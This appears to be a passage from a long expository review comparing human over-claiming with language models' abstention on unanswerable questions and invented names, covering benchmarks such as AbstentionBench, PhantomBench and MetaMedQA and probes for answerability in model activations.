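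In *Measuring cognitive ability with the overclaiming technique*, Paulhus and Harms (2004) also tried two simpler scores. They measured accuracy as the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, and bias as the sum of the two rates. In the example, accuracy is 0.19 and bias is 0.69 before the threshold moves. The simple accuracy score was about as closely related to IQ as d′.

Not recognizing a name is weak evidence that it is invented. At the same rates, 0.44 for real items and 0.25 for invented ones, a student finds about 67 real items and 22 or 23 invented ones unfamiliar. Only a quarter of the unfamiliar items are invented, compared with a fifth of the whole list. A student who rates an item 0 is also not claiming that it does not exist, since students are never asked about that.

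### Why people over-claim

Students who scored high on a test of narcissism also had higher bias scores. In another experiment, Paulhus and colleagues told some students that some items on the list did not exist and told others only that some items were very difficult. The warning reduced over-claiming, though narcissistic students still over-claimed more than others. Students over-claimed more when asked to make as good an impression as possible, even though they all knew about the invented items. People can evidently move their threshold to some extent. Paulhus Lab's *Overclaiming* adds that bias is related to narcissism only on topics the respondent values.

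Vanity may not be the whole explanation. Paulhus and colleagues point out that people who have heard of chlorine might claim to recognize "cholarine", which some of them may take for a misprint, while people who have never heard of chlorine have no reason to find it familiar. Knowing a little about a subject can therefore lead to false alarms. Paulhus and colleagues also found preliminary evidence of a general memory bias independent of narcissism.

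*When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015) found that people who thought they knew a lot about finance were more likely to claim knowledge of invented financial concepts, regardless of how much they actually knew. The effect was specific to the subject, so people who rated their knowledge of biology highly over-claimed in biology. This complicates the lack-of-knowledge inference, because an expert's failure to remember something is good evidence that it does not exist, but people who consider themselves experts are less likely to admit that they don't remember it.

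### Comparing people with language models

Researchers can also calculate the signal-detection measures d′ and *c* for a language model, because they need only its yes-or-no answers about whether it knows each item on a list of real and invented items. The logic of the lack-of-knowledge inference also applies to models, since the formula for missing memories holds for them as well as for people. However, experiments on people cannot show whether models actually reason this way.

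Other comparisons between people and models are only analogies. Response times have no obvious equivalent within a model, which passes every token through the same layers whether the title is *Pride and Prejudice* or *Starlight Reverie*. Human recollection includes the circumstances in which a person learned something, but when researchers say that a model recalls a fact, they usually mean only that it can produce it. Familiarity is a closer match. Researchers can look for a familiarity signal in a model's activations, but they have to establish that it exists and affects the answer.

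The causes of over-claiming may also differ between people and models. Students claimed more when they wanted to impress, while tests that give no credit for "I don't know" encourage models to guess. Both pressures favour a lower threshold for claiming knowledge, but a model that describes the plot of *Starlight Reverie* need not have any desire like the students'. The effect of a familiar-looking name, such as "cholarine" with its resemblance to chlorine, is easier to test in models. Many invented names in *PhantomBench* also consist of familiar parts, so a researcher could check whether a model makes more false alarms on these than on names built from rare parts.

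## How often models decline each kind of question

Tests of abstention usually report either recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, or the hallucination rate, the share on which it gives a substantive answer instead. The two add up to 100%. Neither measures how the model handles answerable questions, so a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have perfect recall. Some tests therefore also report precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate, or the F1 score, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low.

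### Early tests

Known Unknowns is a set of 46 questions in BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks from 2022. Half of them have no known answer, for example because they are about future events or unsolved problems.

SelfAware, the dataset from *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, has 1,032 unanswerable questions and 2,337 answerable ones. In 2023, GPT-4 had an F1 score of 75.5 on it, compared with 84.9 for human volunteers. The researchers detected abstention by measuring how closely the sentences of a reply resembled stock expressions of uncertainty. These scores provide little evidence of how models handle questions about invented names, which fit none of SelfAware's groups of unanswerable questions.

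Tests with invented names soon followed. UnknownBench (2024), by Liu, Wang and colleagues, contains both unanswerable questions about nonexistent concepts and answerable ones about real things. Most of the models they tested did not consistently decline the unanswerable questions or express uncertainty about them. HalluLens (2025), by Bang, Ji and colleagues, includes invented animals, plants and medicines, whose names combine parts of real ones, as well as businesses, events and products generated by language models. Jung and Gonen object that most such tests either cover few subjects or depend on names generated by language models, which makes them hard to extend.

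### AbstentionBench

For AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and ran 20 models on them. A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified each reply as an abstention or not. Average recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declined, ranged from 0.43 to 0.71.

The models were nearly perfect on Known Unknowns, but their recall was close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions from which the researchers had removed all information about the patient. The leading models handled only one category well, questions with unknown answers.

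The table below gives results for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, from a rerun of Kirichenko and colleagues' test in Inspect Evals, a public collection of evaluations. The rerun used at most 100 questions per dataset.

| Dataset | Why the model should abstain | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Known Unknowns | Future events, unsolved problems | 0.91 |
| Known Unknown Questions | Several reasons, including future events and false premises | 0.75 |
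| ALCUNA | Too little information about a real or fictional species | 0.72 |
| SelfAware | Several reasons, without labels | 0.61 |
| FalseQA | False premise | 0.53 |
| QAQA | Questionable assumption | 0.50 |

ALCUNA tests whether a model abstains when the prompt gives it too little data to answer. The prompt supplies data on related species and then asks about the species in question. Many of these species are fictional, but whether or not a species is real, the correct reply when the data are insufficient is "there is not enough information here", not "there is no such species". The 0.72 therefore doesn't show how well the model notices invented names.

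The false-premise questions come closer to testing for nonexistent things, but many of them concern real ones. One asks when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*, and a model can catch the mistake by recalling that Mark Twain wrote it. OLMo 7B, another small open model, replied that Orwell started the book in 1938. Another prompt is just the words "doable computer circle forest". OLMo took this as the name of a real thing and described a virtual forest for controlling computer programs. AbstentionBench has no category for nonexistent entities, so it classifies this prompt as having unclear intent.

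Larger models did no better. Llama 3.1 had an average recall of 0.66 with 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights), 0.64 with 70 billion and 0.68 with 405 billion. Reasoning training, which teaches a model to write out a long chain of thought before it answers, made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models from which developers had made them:

| Original model | Recall | Reasoning version | Recall |
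|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.71 | s1.1 32B | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.66 | DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 0.46 |

The drops are 28 and 20 percentage points, which average to the 24% that Kirichenko and colleagues report. Recall fell by more than a third of its original level. On the same datasets, both reasoning models gave more correct answers to answerable questions than the originals did. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had a recall of 0.66, but it has no version without reasoning training for comparison.

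Instructions also affect how often models decline. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's question) that told models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient and to question incorrect assumptions. The prompt raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models, with little loss of precision.

### Newer models on the same questions

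The best-known models in AbstentionBench, GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them. *TIAR* (2026) describes a method for training models to abstain, applies it to Llama 3.1 8B, and compares the result with more recent commercial models on some of the same datasets. The results for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 below come from *Abstention on AbstentionBench BB Known Unk* and *Abstention on AbstentionBench QAQA*, two pages on Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark scores.

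| Model | Recall on Known Unknowns | Recall on QAQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B with TIAR training | 100% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 96% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 | 83% | 67% |

All four models did better on unknown answers than on questionable assumptions, as the untrained Llama 3.1 8B did in the rerun. The differences between the models are less reliable because each test probably had few questions. The percentages match whole numbers of questions out of 23 for Known Unknowns and 27 for QAQA, which would make each question worth about four points. If so, Gemini 3 missed four of the 23 Known Unknowns questions and GPT-5.2 missed one.

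A small model from 2024 can score 91% on Known Unknowns without special training, which leaves little room to measure improvement. The test has also been public since 2022, so newer models may have seen its questions during training. Good models still make mistakes on QAQA, but it mixes questions about nonexistent things with questions that make wrong assumptions about real ones, such as when *Game of Thrones* is coming to Netflix.

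### Invented terms and entities

PhantomBench contains only invented names, and many more of them, with 36,901 terms, such as "urodynamic carotid stenosis", and 25,510 entities, such as the "Dock Hill miners' strike". Jung and Gonen tested 23 models, six open ones on the full set and the rest on samples. They asked whether each thing exists, what it is or means, when it appeared or happened, and where. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each reply was an abstention.

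On the full set, the hallucination rate averaged 16.2% for questions about existence and 33.4% for questions about meaning. Rates varied far more between models than between question types. The overall rate was 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, 9.1% for Qwen 2.5 7B, 33.9% for Mistral 7B and 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. All four are fairly small, and Gemma 3 is newer than Llama 3.1.

For the commercial Gemini models and several others, Jung and Gonen used samples of 1,060 terms and 1,200 entities. The table gives hallucination rates in percent.

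| Model | Terms: exists? | Meaning? | When? | Where? | Entities: exists? | Meaning? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3 | 41.6 | 14.1 | 27.1 | 9.0 | 30.8 | 14.3 | 27.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8 | 37.0 | 7.0 | 19.2 | 8.7 | 18.9 | 10.8 | 21.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 40.5 | 22.3 | 30.7 | 14.2 | 38.0 | 25.7 | 34.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 72.7 | 4.7 | 61.5 | 56.2 | 80.4 |
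| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 | 47.5 | 86.0 | 77.3 | 85.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 3.7 |

Newer models are not clearly better. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest model in the test, had higher rates than Gemini 3.5 Flash on seven of the eight kinds of question.

### What changes when a question assumes existence

Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted the existence of 67 of the 1,060 invented terms when asked directly, but explained the meaning of 441. It therefore explained at least 374 terms that it doubted or rejected when asked whether they existed. A user who wants to know what "pericline circuit" means has no reason to ask first whether it exists, and so is likely to get the worse of the two replies.

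Jung and Gonen suggest that models are more likely to make things up when a question presupposes that its subject exists. That is probably part of the explanation, but "When did X first emerge?" presupposes existence just as much as "What does X mean?" does, and the results for the two differ. For terms, Gemini 3.6 Flash made things up 14.1% of the time when asked about dates, which is 8 points more than when asked about existence and 27 points less than when asked about meaning. Llama 3.1 8B made things up less often about dates (0.9%) than about existence (14.3%), the opposite of what we would expect if only presupposition mattered.

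How often models decline also seems to depend on the kind of answer a question calls for. A date has to be specific, so a model can easily detect when it has none to offer. A meaning can be put together from the parts of a name, and anyone who knows what hemophilia and lymphoma are can suggest what "hemophilia lymphoma" might be. Jung and Gonen offer a similar explanation. They also asked about the origin of some terms' names, their applications and their relations to other concepts. These questions leave room for many plausible answers, and they produced higher hallucination rates than questions about dates and places.

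A guess at a term's meaning from the parts of its name can count as an abstention, because the judge is instructed to accept any reply that expresses enough uncertainty. For example, "this might refer to a lymphoma in a patient with hemophilia" can pass, while the same explanation without "might" would fail. Some of the gap between existence and meaning questions may therefore reflect how often models omit such hedges. To isolate the effect of presupposition, a researcher could compare "What does X mean?" with "Is there a term X, and if so, what does it mean?", since both call for the same kind of answer.

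Hallucination rates also varied with the invented names themselves. Across seven open models, the rates were higher for names to which a language model assigned a higher probability, names whose words followed each other more smoothly, and names that were closer to the real concept from which Jung and Gonen derived them. The correlations are weak, about 0.2, but they have the same sign in every model. People may also mistake names like "cholarine" for real ones.

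### Size, reasoning and specialist training

Within one family of models, Qwen 3, hallucination rates mostly fell as the models grew and then rose again for the largest. For questions about where an invented entity was, the rates were:

| Parameters | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | 33.3% | 24.8% | 18.6% | 16.1% | 43.1% |

The Llama models show a similar rise on the same questions, from 3.7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 36.2% for Llama 3.3 70B, although these two belong to different releases and so differ in more than size. AbstentionBench, which uses a much broader mix of questions, found that size had almost no effect in Llama models. Together, these results give no reason to expect a larger model to be better at noticing invented names.

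The reasoning models in PhantomBench did well when asked directly whether something existed and badly otherwise. At its low reasoning setting, GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, wrongly accepted only 4.1% of invented terms but gave a place for 72.7% of them. The rate for places fell to 43.9% at the medium setting, but this improvement is uncertain because Jung and Gonen could calculate rates only for replies that reached a final answer. The model finished 24.5% of its replies to this question before running out of space at the medium setting, compared with 99.8% at the low setting, and the terms on which it finished may have been easier. Unlike AbstentionBench, PhantomBench does not pair each reasoning model with a counterpart that lacks reasoning training.

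Extra training in a field did not consistently help models recognize invented terms from that field. On invented medical terms, MedGemma 4B had an average hallucination rate of 47.2%, compared with 90.1% for the general Gemma 3 4B, but BioMistral 7B had a rate of 76.0%, compared with 66.8% for its general counterpart. On invented legal terms, the legal model SaulLM 7B had a rate of 89.7%, compared with 63.8% for its general counterpart. Specialist training may make the parts of an invented term more familiar as well as teaching the model which terms are real, though Jung and Gonen did not test this explanation.

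### Abstaining on real things

A model can have a low hallucination rate because it abstains often on questions of all kinds. To test for this, Jung and Gonen asked the same kinds of questions about common real concepts, which appear at least 500 times in the documents they used to screen the invented names. Most models abstained more on the invented names than on the common concepts. But the three models with the lowest hallucination rates, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more than the others on the common concepts. In signal detection terms, a low threshold for abstaining explains part of their low hallucination rates.

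Jung and Gonen then compared invented names with rare real ones, which appear no more than 15 times in the same documents. They tested eight models on four kinds of question about both terms and entities, for a total of 64 combinations. Where a model abstained often on invented names, it generally also did so on rare real ones, with a correlation of 0.78. The correlation between invented names and common concepts was only 0.31.

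They present this as an advantage of the test, since developers can use invented names, which are easy to produce, in place of rare real ones to find where a model is unreliable. But the correlation also suggests that the models have trouble telling a nonexistent entity from an obscure one, though it doesn't prove this, because two rates can rise and fall together while one is always higher.

The models also worded their abstentions similarly for invented and rare real names. Jung and Gonen sorted the abstentions into five types: expressing uncertainty, suggesting that the user meant something else, asking for context, guessing from the parts of the name, and declining to give one detail while treating the thing as real. They then compared the mix of types between groups of names, on a scale from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with nothing in common. The median difference was 0.09 between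 invented and rare real names, and 0.43 between invented and common ones.

So when models decline a question about an invented term, they mostly do it the way they would decline one about a rare real term. That is reasonable if neither name produces any memory, because the formula for missing memories then gives the same evidence in both cases. However, none of the five types is a flat denial. "I don't know this term" and "I cannot confirm that this term exists" both count as uncertainty, so the sorting cannot show how often models say that something does not exist, or how often they say so about something real.

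An abstention can also contain false statements. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions closely and found that 23 made specific claims about related things, and 11 of those 23 included something false or nonexistent. When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" took place, Mistral 7B replied that this was not a widely known accident, then described a shuttle train collision at Los Angeles International Airport on November 1, 2017. Under the scoring rule, a reply like this can count as a success.

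### A hundred questions about a fictional organ

The most recent models tested on invented names are those in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues, 2025), which used MetaMedQA, a set of 1,373 multiple-choice medical questions. A hundred of them are about an organ that does not exist. Every question has four substantive options, followed by "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". For questions about the fictional organ, only the last option is scored as correct.

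Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, gave the questions to two models in September 2026. GPT-6 Sol is a large language model from OpenAI. Jev, from the company TypeSafe AI, does not write text at all. It reads a case and assigns a probability to each option it receives, so it cannot make up an answer that isn't on the list. On the 100 questions about the fictional organ, the models chose as follows:

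| Model | A substantive option | "None of the above" | "I don't know or cannot answer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 52 | 38 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium reasoning | 63 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Sol, no reasoning | 40 | 56 | 4 |

By the answer key, all three models failed at least 90 questions. The key is strict because it does not count "None of the above" as a rejection. A student who knew that an organ does not exist could sensibly choose that option, since no statement about the organ's hormones is true. If "None of the above" also counts as a rejection, the hallucination rates are 52%, 63% and 40%. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol chose "I don't know" slightly more often, but it also picked a substantive option 23 more times, so reasoning helped slightly by the key and hurt by the looser count.

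The models showed some sign of reacting to the fictional organ. MetaMedQA has another 62 questions for which "I don't know" is correct, including malformed ones that refer to missing images or recordings. On those, GPT-6 Sol with reasoning chose "None of the above" only twice and Jev three times, far less often than for the fictional organ. The models may have detected something wrong with the organ, or the options about it may just have looked less convincing.

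The models rarely chose "I don't know." Jev chose it 18 times in the whole exam and was right 17 times, and GPT-6 Sol with reasoning chose it 16 times and was right 14 times. GPT-6 Sol was much better at noticing that the right option was missing, choosing "None of the above" for 73.9% of the questions where it was correct. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), a reanalysis of MetaMedQA with other models, argues that recognizing a missing answer and detecting an unknown one may be separate abilities.

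Neither model was warned that some questions might be unanswerable. According to Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, such a warning made a large difference in the earlier study by Griot and colleagues. Without it, GPT-4o chose "I don't know" for 3.7% of the 162 questions where that was the correct answer. With it, GPT-4o did so for between 44.4% and 51.8%, depending on the prompt. Those 162 questions include the malformed ones, so the effect on questions about the fictional organ alone may be larger or smaller.

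GPT-4o did much better after a warning than by default, but it still missed about half of the questions. As with the students in the over-claiming experiments, the warning may simply lower the threshold for saying "I don't know". Testing this would also require checking how often a warned model declines questions it would otherwise have answered correctly.

### Comparing rates across tests

It is risky to conclude from the near-perfect results on Known Unknowns and the high hallucination rates in PhantomBench that models understand the future better than nonexistence. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 79% of AbstentionBench's questions with unknown answers and on about 93% of PhantomBench's questions about invented names, averaged over the four kinds of question. Taken at face value, these figures mean that this model is better at nonexistence.

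The two groups of questions differ in other ways besides the reason for abstaining. AbstentionBench's category for unknown answers includes requests the model cannot carry out, such as translating an audio file it never received. PhantomBench includes questions about dates, on which this model nearly always abstained, and questions about meaning, on which it did worse. A different mix of questions would change either figure.

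The definitions of abstention differ as well. MetaMedQA counts only one answer option as abstention, and a model cannot add a caveat to its choice. AbstentionBench accepts any reply with enough caveats or an objection to the question. PhantomBench accepts a reply that answers a revised question, but it can count a reply as a hallucination if the model switches from an invented term to a similar real one without saying so. For example, a model asked about "deathinducing excitation" may describe the death-inducing signaling complex, which is real. A reader who doesn't notice the switch is misled about the name, but not necessarily about the biology.

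Judges are another source of error. Kirichenko and colleagues' judge agreed with human labels on 88% of replies. Its prompt included the correct decision for each question but advised against relying on it too much. The instructions for PhantomBench's judge also revealed the correct decision by stating that the term did not exist. A judge with this information may read a vague reply more generously, or more strictly, than a user would. Jung and Gonen compared their judge with four people on 120 replies, and it agreed with the others about as well as any one of the people did.

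Models also differ widely in how readily they decline questions of any kind. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science and allowed them to decline to choose. When the correct option was available, ChatGPT Astra declined 63.0% of the time and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, 0.2%. The Claude models declined between 36.1% and 48.5% of the time, and the Gemini models about 6%. The researchers then replaced the correct option with a wrong one, so that declining was the only right response. Every model declined more often, but the largest increase was 11.1 percentage points, for ChatGPT Astra, and only two of the eight increases were statistically significant.

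A test made up only of questions with no correct option would have given ChatGPT Astra a recall of 74.1% and made it look far better than most of the others. The measures from signal detection theory give a different impression. If declining counts as a hit when the correct option is missing and as a false alarm when it is present, then

d′ = z(0.741) − z(0.630) = 0.65 − 0.33 = 0.32

This separation is weaker than the one the students achieved between real and invented items, with a d′ of 0.52. The comparison is a little unfair, because a model that cannot answer the question is right to decline even when the correct option is listed. But the high recall clearly comes more from a general tendency to decline than from detecting that the correct option is missing.

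Comparisons within a single test are safer because the models, the judge and the definition of abstention stay the same. In such comparisons, Llama 3.1 8B and three newer commercial models do better on questions with unknown answers than on questions with questionable assumptions. Most models accept fewer invented terms when asked whether the terms exist than when asked what they mean. Reasoning training lowered recall in both pairs that Kirichenko and colleagues examined. None of these tests directly compares unknowable questions with questions about nonexistent entities.

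A direct comparison would need matched questions of both kinds. A researcher could ask the same models who won the election of 2012 and who will win in 2036, then who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote *Starlight Reverie*. With many such pairs and the same judge throughout, d′ would measure how well each model tells the answerable question in a pair from the unanswerable one. The result would still depend on the choice of real books. If they were all famous novels, a model could do well by declining every title it does not recognize. Books like *The Rebel of the Family* would test whether it can tell an obscure title from an invented one.

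## Signals of unanswerable questions inside the model

A model that makes up an author for *Starlight Reverie* may still process the title differently from *Pride and Prejudice* before it writes its first word. The difference would not be visible in the reply, but it might be in the activations, where researchers look for it with probes. These probes usually target answerability, which is whether a question has an answer that could properly be given. If one probe worked equally well on questions about the 2036 election and *Starlight Reverie*, the abilities to recognize what cannot be known and what does not exist would probably share a signal.

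### How to build an answerability probe

A researcher builds an answerability probe in the same way as a probe for invented titles, but from answerable and unanswerable questions. At the last token of the prompt, the model has processed the whole question but has written nothing. Logistic regression turns the weighted sum of the activations at that point into a probability:

P(answerable) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*w·h* + *b*)</sup>)

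Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. The probability is 0.5 when *w·h* + *b* is 0 and 0.88 when *w·h* + *b* is 2.

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, trained probes on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions. A question was unanswerable if the passage that came with it did not contain the answer. On the reading test SQuAD 2.0, the model Flan-T5 XXL had an F1 score of 37.3 for declining unanswerable questions. A probe on its activations scored 89.9, while declining every question would score about 67. The activations therefore contained information that the replies did not reflect. The model could use this information, since its own score rose to 91.5 when the prompt included a note that a question might be unanswerable. In another model, erasing the probe's direction from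 the activations lowered the score from 50.1 to 31.2.

In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) used a simpler method, also with passages. Their direction, *v*, is the average activation on unanswerable questions minus the average on answerable ones. Itai and colleagues built their direction for invented names in a similar way. Lavi, Milo and Geva calculated *v* at many layers and positions, and kept the version that most increased the probability of the reply "unanswerable" when they added it during a run. They scored each new question by how far its activations lie along *v*. On datasets not used for training, this score lost less accuracy than logistic regression did. Adding a large multiple of *v* made the models abstain on 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2% of answerable ones. The direction evidently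 controls abstention, but adding it does not make a model better at choosing which questions to abstain on.

In contrast, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) worked with ordinary text in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, using a larger model's confidence to decide what a small model could have known. Their probes trained on Wikipedia articles also reached an AUROC above 0.8 on other material, such as computer code. This suggests that the probes had learned more than the vocabulary of one subject.

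### Right, wrong and unanswerable

Many methods for making models abstain rely on confidence, the probability a model assigns to its own answer. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested whether confidence and activations carry the same information. Four models answered 300 questions each from SelfAware and a fifth answered 240, with half of the questions unanswerable. For each model, Wagner then sorted the questions into those it answered correctly, those it answered wrongly and those that were unanswerable.

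Confidence consisted of two numbers, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and a measure of how widely the model spread probability over possible first tokens. Wagner trained one classifier on these numbers and another on the activations at the end of the prompt. Each predicted whether a question was answerable and, among answerable questions, whether the model's answer was correct. The table gives the AUROC on questions held back from training.

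| Signal and target | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, correct or wrong | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Confidence, answerable or not | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Activations, correct or wrong | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Activations, answerable or not | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The models' confidence predicted correctness fairly well but answerability poorly. Activations predicted answerability almost perfectly in every model, and also predicted correctness well in the three larger ones.

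The averages for Gemma 2 2B show how the three groups differ. Both scores are in standard deviations, with 0 as the overall average.

| Group | Confidence | Answerability score |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answered wrongly | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

The model's confidence is similar for unanswerable questions and questions it gets wrong. The answerability score doesn't distinguish questions the model gets wrong from those it gets right. If Gemma doesn't know who wrote a real novel, low confidence is the useful warning, since the answerability score wouldn't flag a question that has an answer.

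Wagner retrained the probe without any wrongly answered questions, because these had been labeled answerable along with the correctly answered ones, which could have produced this result. The retrained probe still placed the wrongly answered questions near the correctly answered ones, between 71% and 85% of the way from the unanswerable group to the correctly answered group.

Wagner also combined the two scores, so that a model answered only if both were high enough. The thresholds had to limit the model to answering at most 15% of unanswerable questions and giving at most half of its wrong answers. On the test questions, Llama 3.1 8B kept 12 of its 16 correct answers under this rule, compared with 5 under a rule that used only confidence. A classifier that merged the scores into one number kept 13. These counts are too small to show which combined method is better, but both did better than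 confidence alone for this model.

### How much the wording gives away

The AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 is less impressive than it looks. Wagner trained another classifier on only the words in each question, without a language model, and it scored 0.87. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) gave more weight to distinctive words and reached 0.94.

The way researchers assembled SelfAware explains these scores. According to *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, the unanswerable questions came from websites such as Quora, and the answerable ones from three existing question-answering datasets. The researchers chose answerable questions close in meaning to the unanswerable ones, but the two sources still differ in style and vocabulary, and both a word classifier and a probe can exploit those differences.

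Kamiński and colleagues tried to remove this influence by subtracting from the activations whatever word counts could predict and training new probes on the rest. In six recent models, these probes scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on SelfAware, so the activations contain information beyond word counts. That information could still reflect a question's style or meaning, which word counts capture poorly.

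Relying on a question's wording to recognize that it is unknowable is not necessarily a flaw, but Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, object to calling this self-knowledge. In the SelfAware dataset, "Do you like to go to the mountains?" is unanswerable for every model, no matter how much the model has stored about mountains, so sorting such questions takes only reading comprehension. Seo and colleagues separate this question-side information from model-side information, such as whether a particular model has stored the answer.

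The right answer to a question about an invented title is the same for every model, but the question's wording does not reveal it. A high score on SelfAware is therefore weak evidence that a model handles invented titles well.

SelfAware is also an imperfect stand-in for questions about the future, private life and the present moment. Only 15 of the 100 unanswerable questions that its makers sorted into groups were about an imagined future.

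A visible cue in a question can also strongly influence whether a model refuses to answer. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. All 147 refusals were on questions about events after the model's training data ended, and nearly all the questions about such events named a year. The model refused none of the 153 questions about obscure older facts, such as who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, and got about two-thirds of them wrong. The choice of questions explains part of this contrast, because many of those about recent events came from files designed to produce refusals.

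Kazei proposes counting only a probe's improvement over the best classifier that uses only the prompt. By this standard, activations added 7.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B when predicting whether the model would refuse or make something up. They added at most 3 points when predicting whether Qwen's answers were correct, which is within the noise.

### Strong signal, few abstentions

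Another experiment compared a probe on Llama 3.1 8B with the model's replies to all 3,369 SelfAware questions. At layer 15 of 32, the probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on answerable and on unanswerable questions) was 97.4%. The model abstained on 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and 27% of the answerable ones, so its abstentions hardly depended on answerability. Some of its abstentions on answerable questions may have been justified because it didn't know the answers.

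The probe's score did not explain which unanswerable questions the model declined. On average, the ones the model answered scored slightly further towards the unanswerable side than the ones it declined.

The 24.4% figure is uncertain. A small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, judged the replies, and the experimenters checked only 15 of its decisions by hand. In the rerun of AbstentionBench, which used a different judge and at most 100 SelfAware questions, the same Llama model abstained on 61%. Many SelfAware questions also ask for preferences, such as whether one would rather go into space or explore the deep sea, and a model that picks one has not made up a fact.

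The experiment covered one model and did not change its activations, so it cannot show why the model recognized unanswerable questions but did not abstain. The wording problem also applies, since the 97.4% figure comes from SelfAware.

### Asking a model whether it knows

Asking the model is simpler than reading its activations. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) introduced P(IK), the probability a model assigns to knowing an answer. Researchers added an extra output to a model with 52 billion parameters to estimate this probability. The model answered each trivia question 30 times, and the extra output learned to predict the share of correct answers. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", P(IK) was 18%, and it rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. The method transferred unevenly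 to other tasks. When the extra output was trained only on trivia, its AUROC was 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.62 on school mathematics problems.

Wagner measured P(IK) without any training, by prompting each model with "Can you correctly answer the following question?" and taking the probability of "yes" relative to "no". On SelfAware, this separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.88 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.81 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.59 to 0.66 for the three Qwen models. So the outputs of some models do contain information about answerability that is missing from their ordinary confidence, when they are asked directly.

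### False premises from real users

To reduce the wording problem, researchers need answerable and unanswerable questions from the same source. For *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) collected about 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Using the most popular reply to each question, they found that about a quarter of the questions contained a false premise. For example, one user asked "How exactly is current stored in power plants?", although power plants don't store it.

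Wagner used 500 questions with false premises and 500 without. The table shows the range of results across the five models for these questions and for SelfAware.

| Signal | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Confidence | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| P(IK), by asking | 0.59–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Activations | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |

Most of the near-perfect separation on SelfAware disappears. Activations still outperform words alone by 0.10 to 0.14 on both datasets. Probes trained on SelfAware scored 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE, close to the scores of probes trained on CREPE itself, so the two kinds of question seem to share some signal. The directions that Lavi and colleagues derived from reading tests transferred better to SelfAware (F1 of 71 to 79) than to CREPE (59 to 62).

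The signal was strong enough to improve replies. When Wagner instructed Llama 3.1 8B to point out false assumptions, it objected to 74% of the questions with false premises, but also to 57% of the sound ones. It claimed, for example, that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. The instruction had mostly lowered the model's threshold for objecting. Wagner then gave the instruction only for the 35% of questions that the probe rated most likely to contain a false premise. The model objected to 42% of the questions with false premises and 14% of the sound ones. This raised d′, a measure of how well its objections distinguished the two kinds of question, from 0.47 to 0.88.

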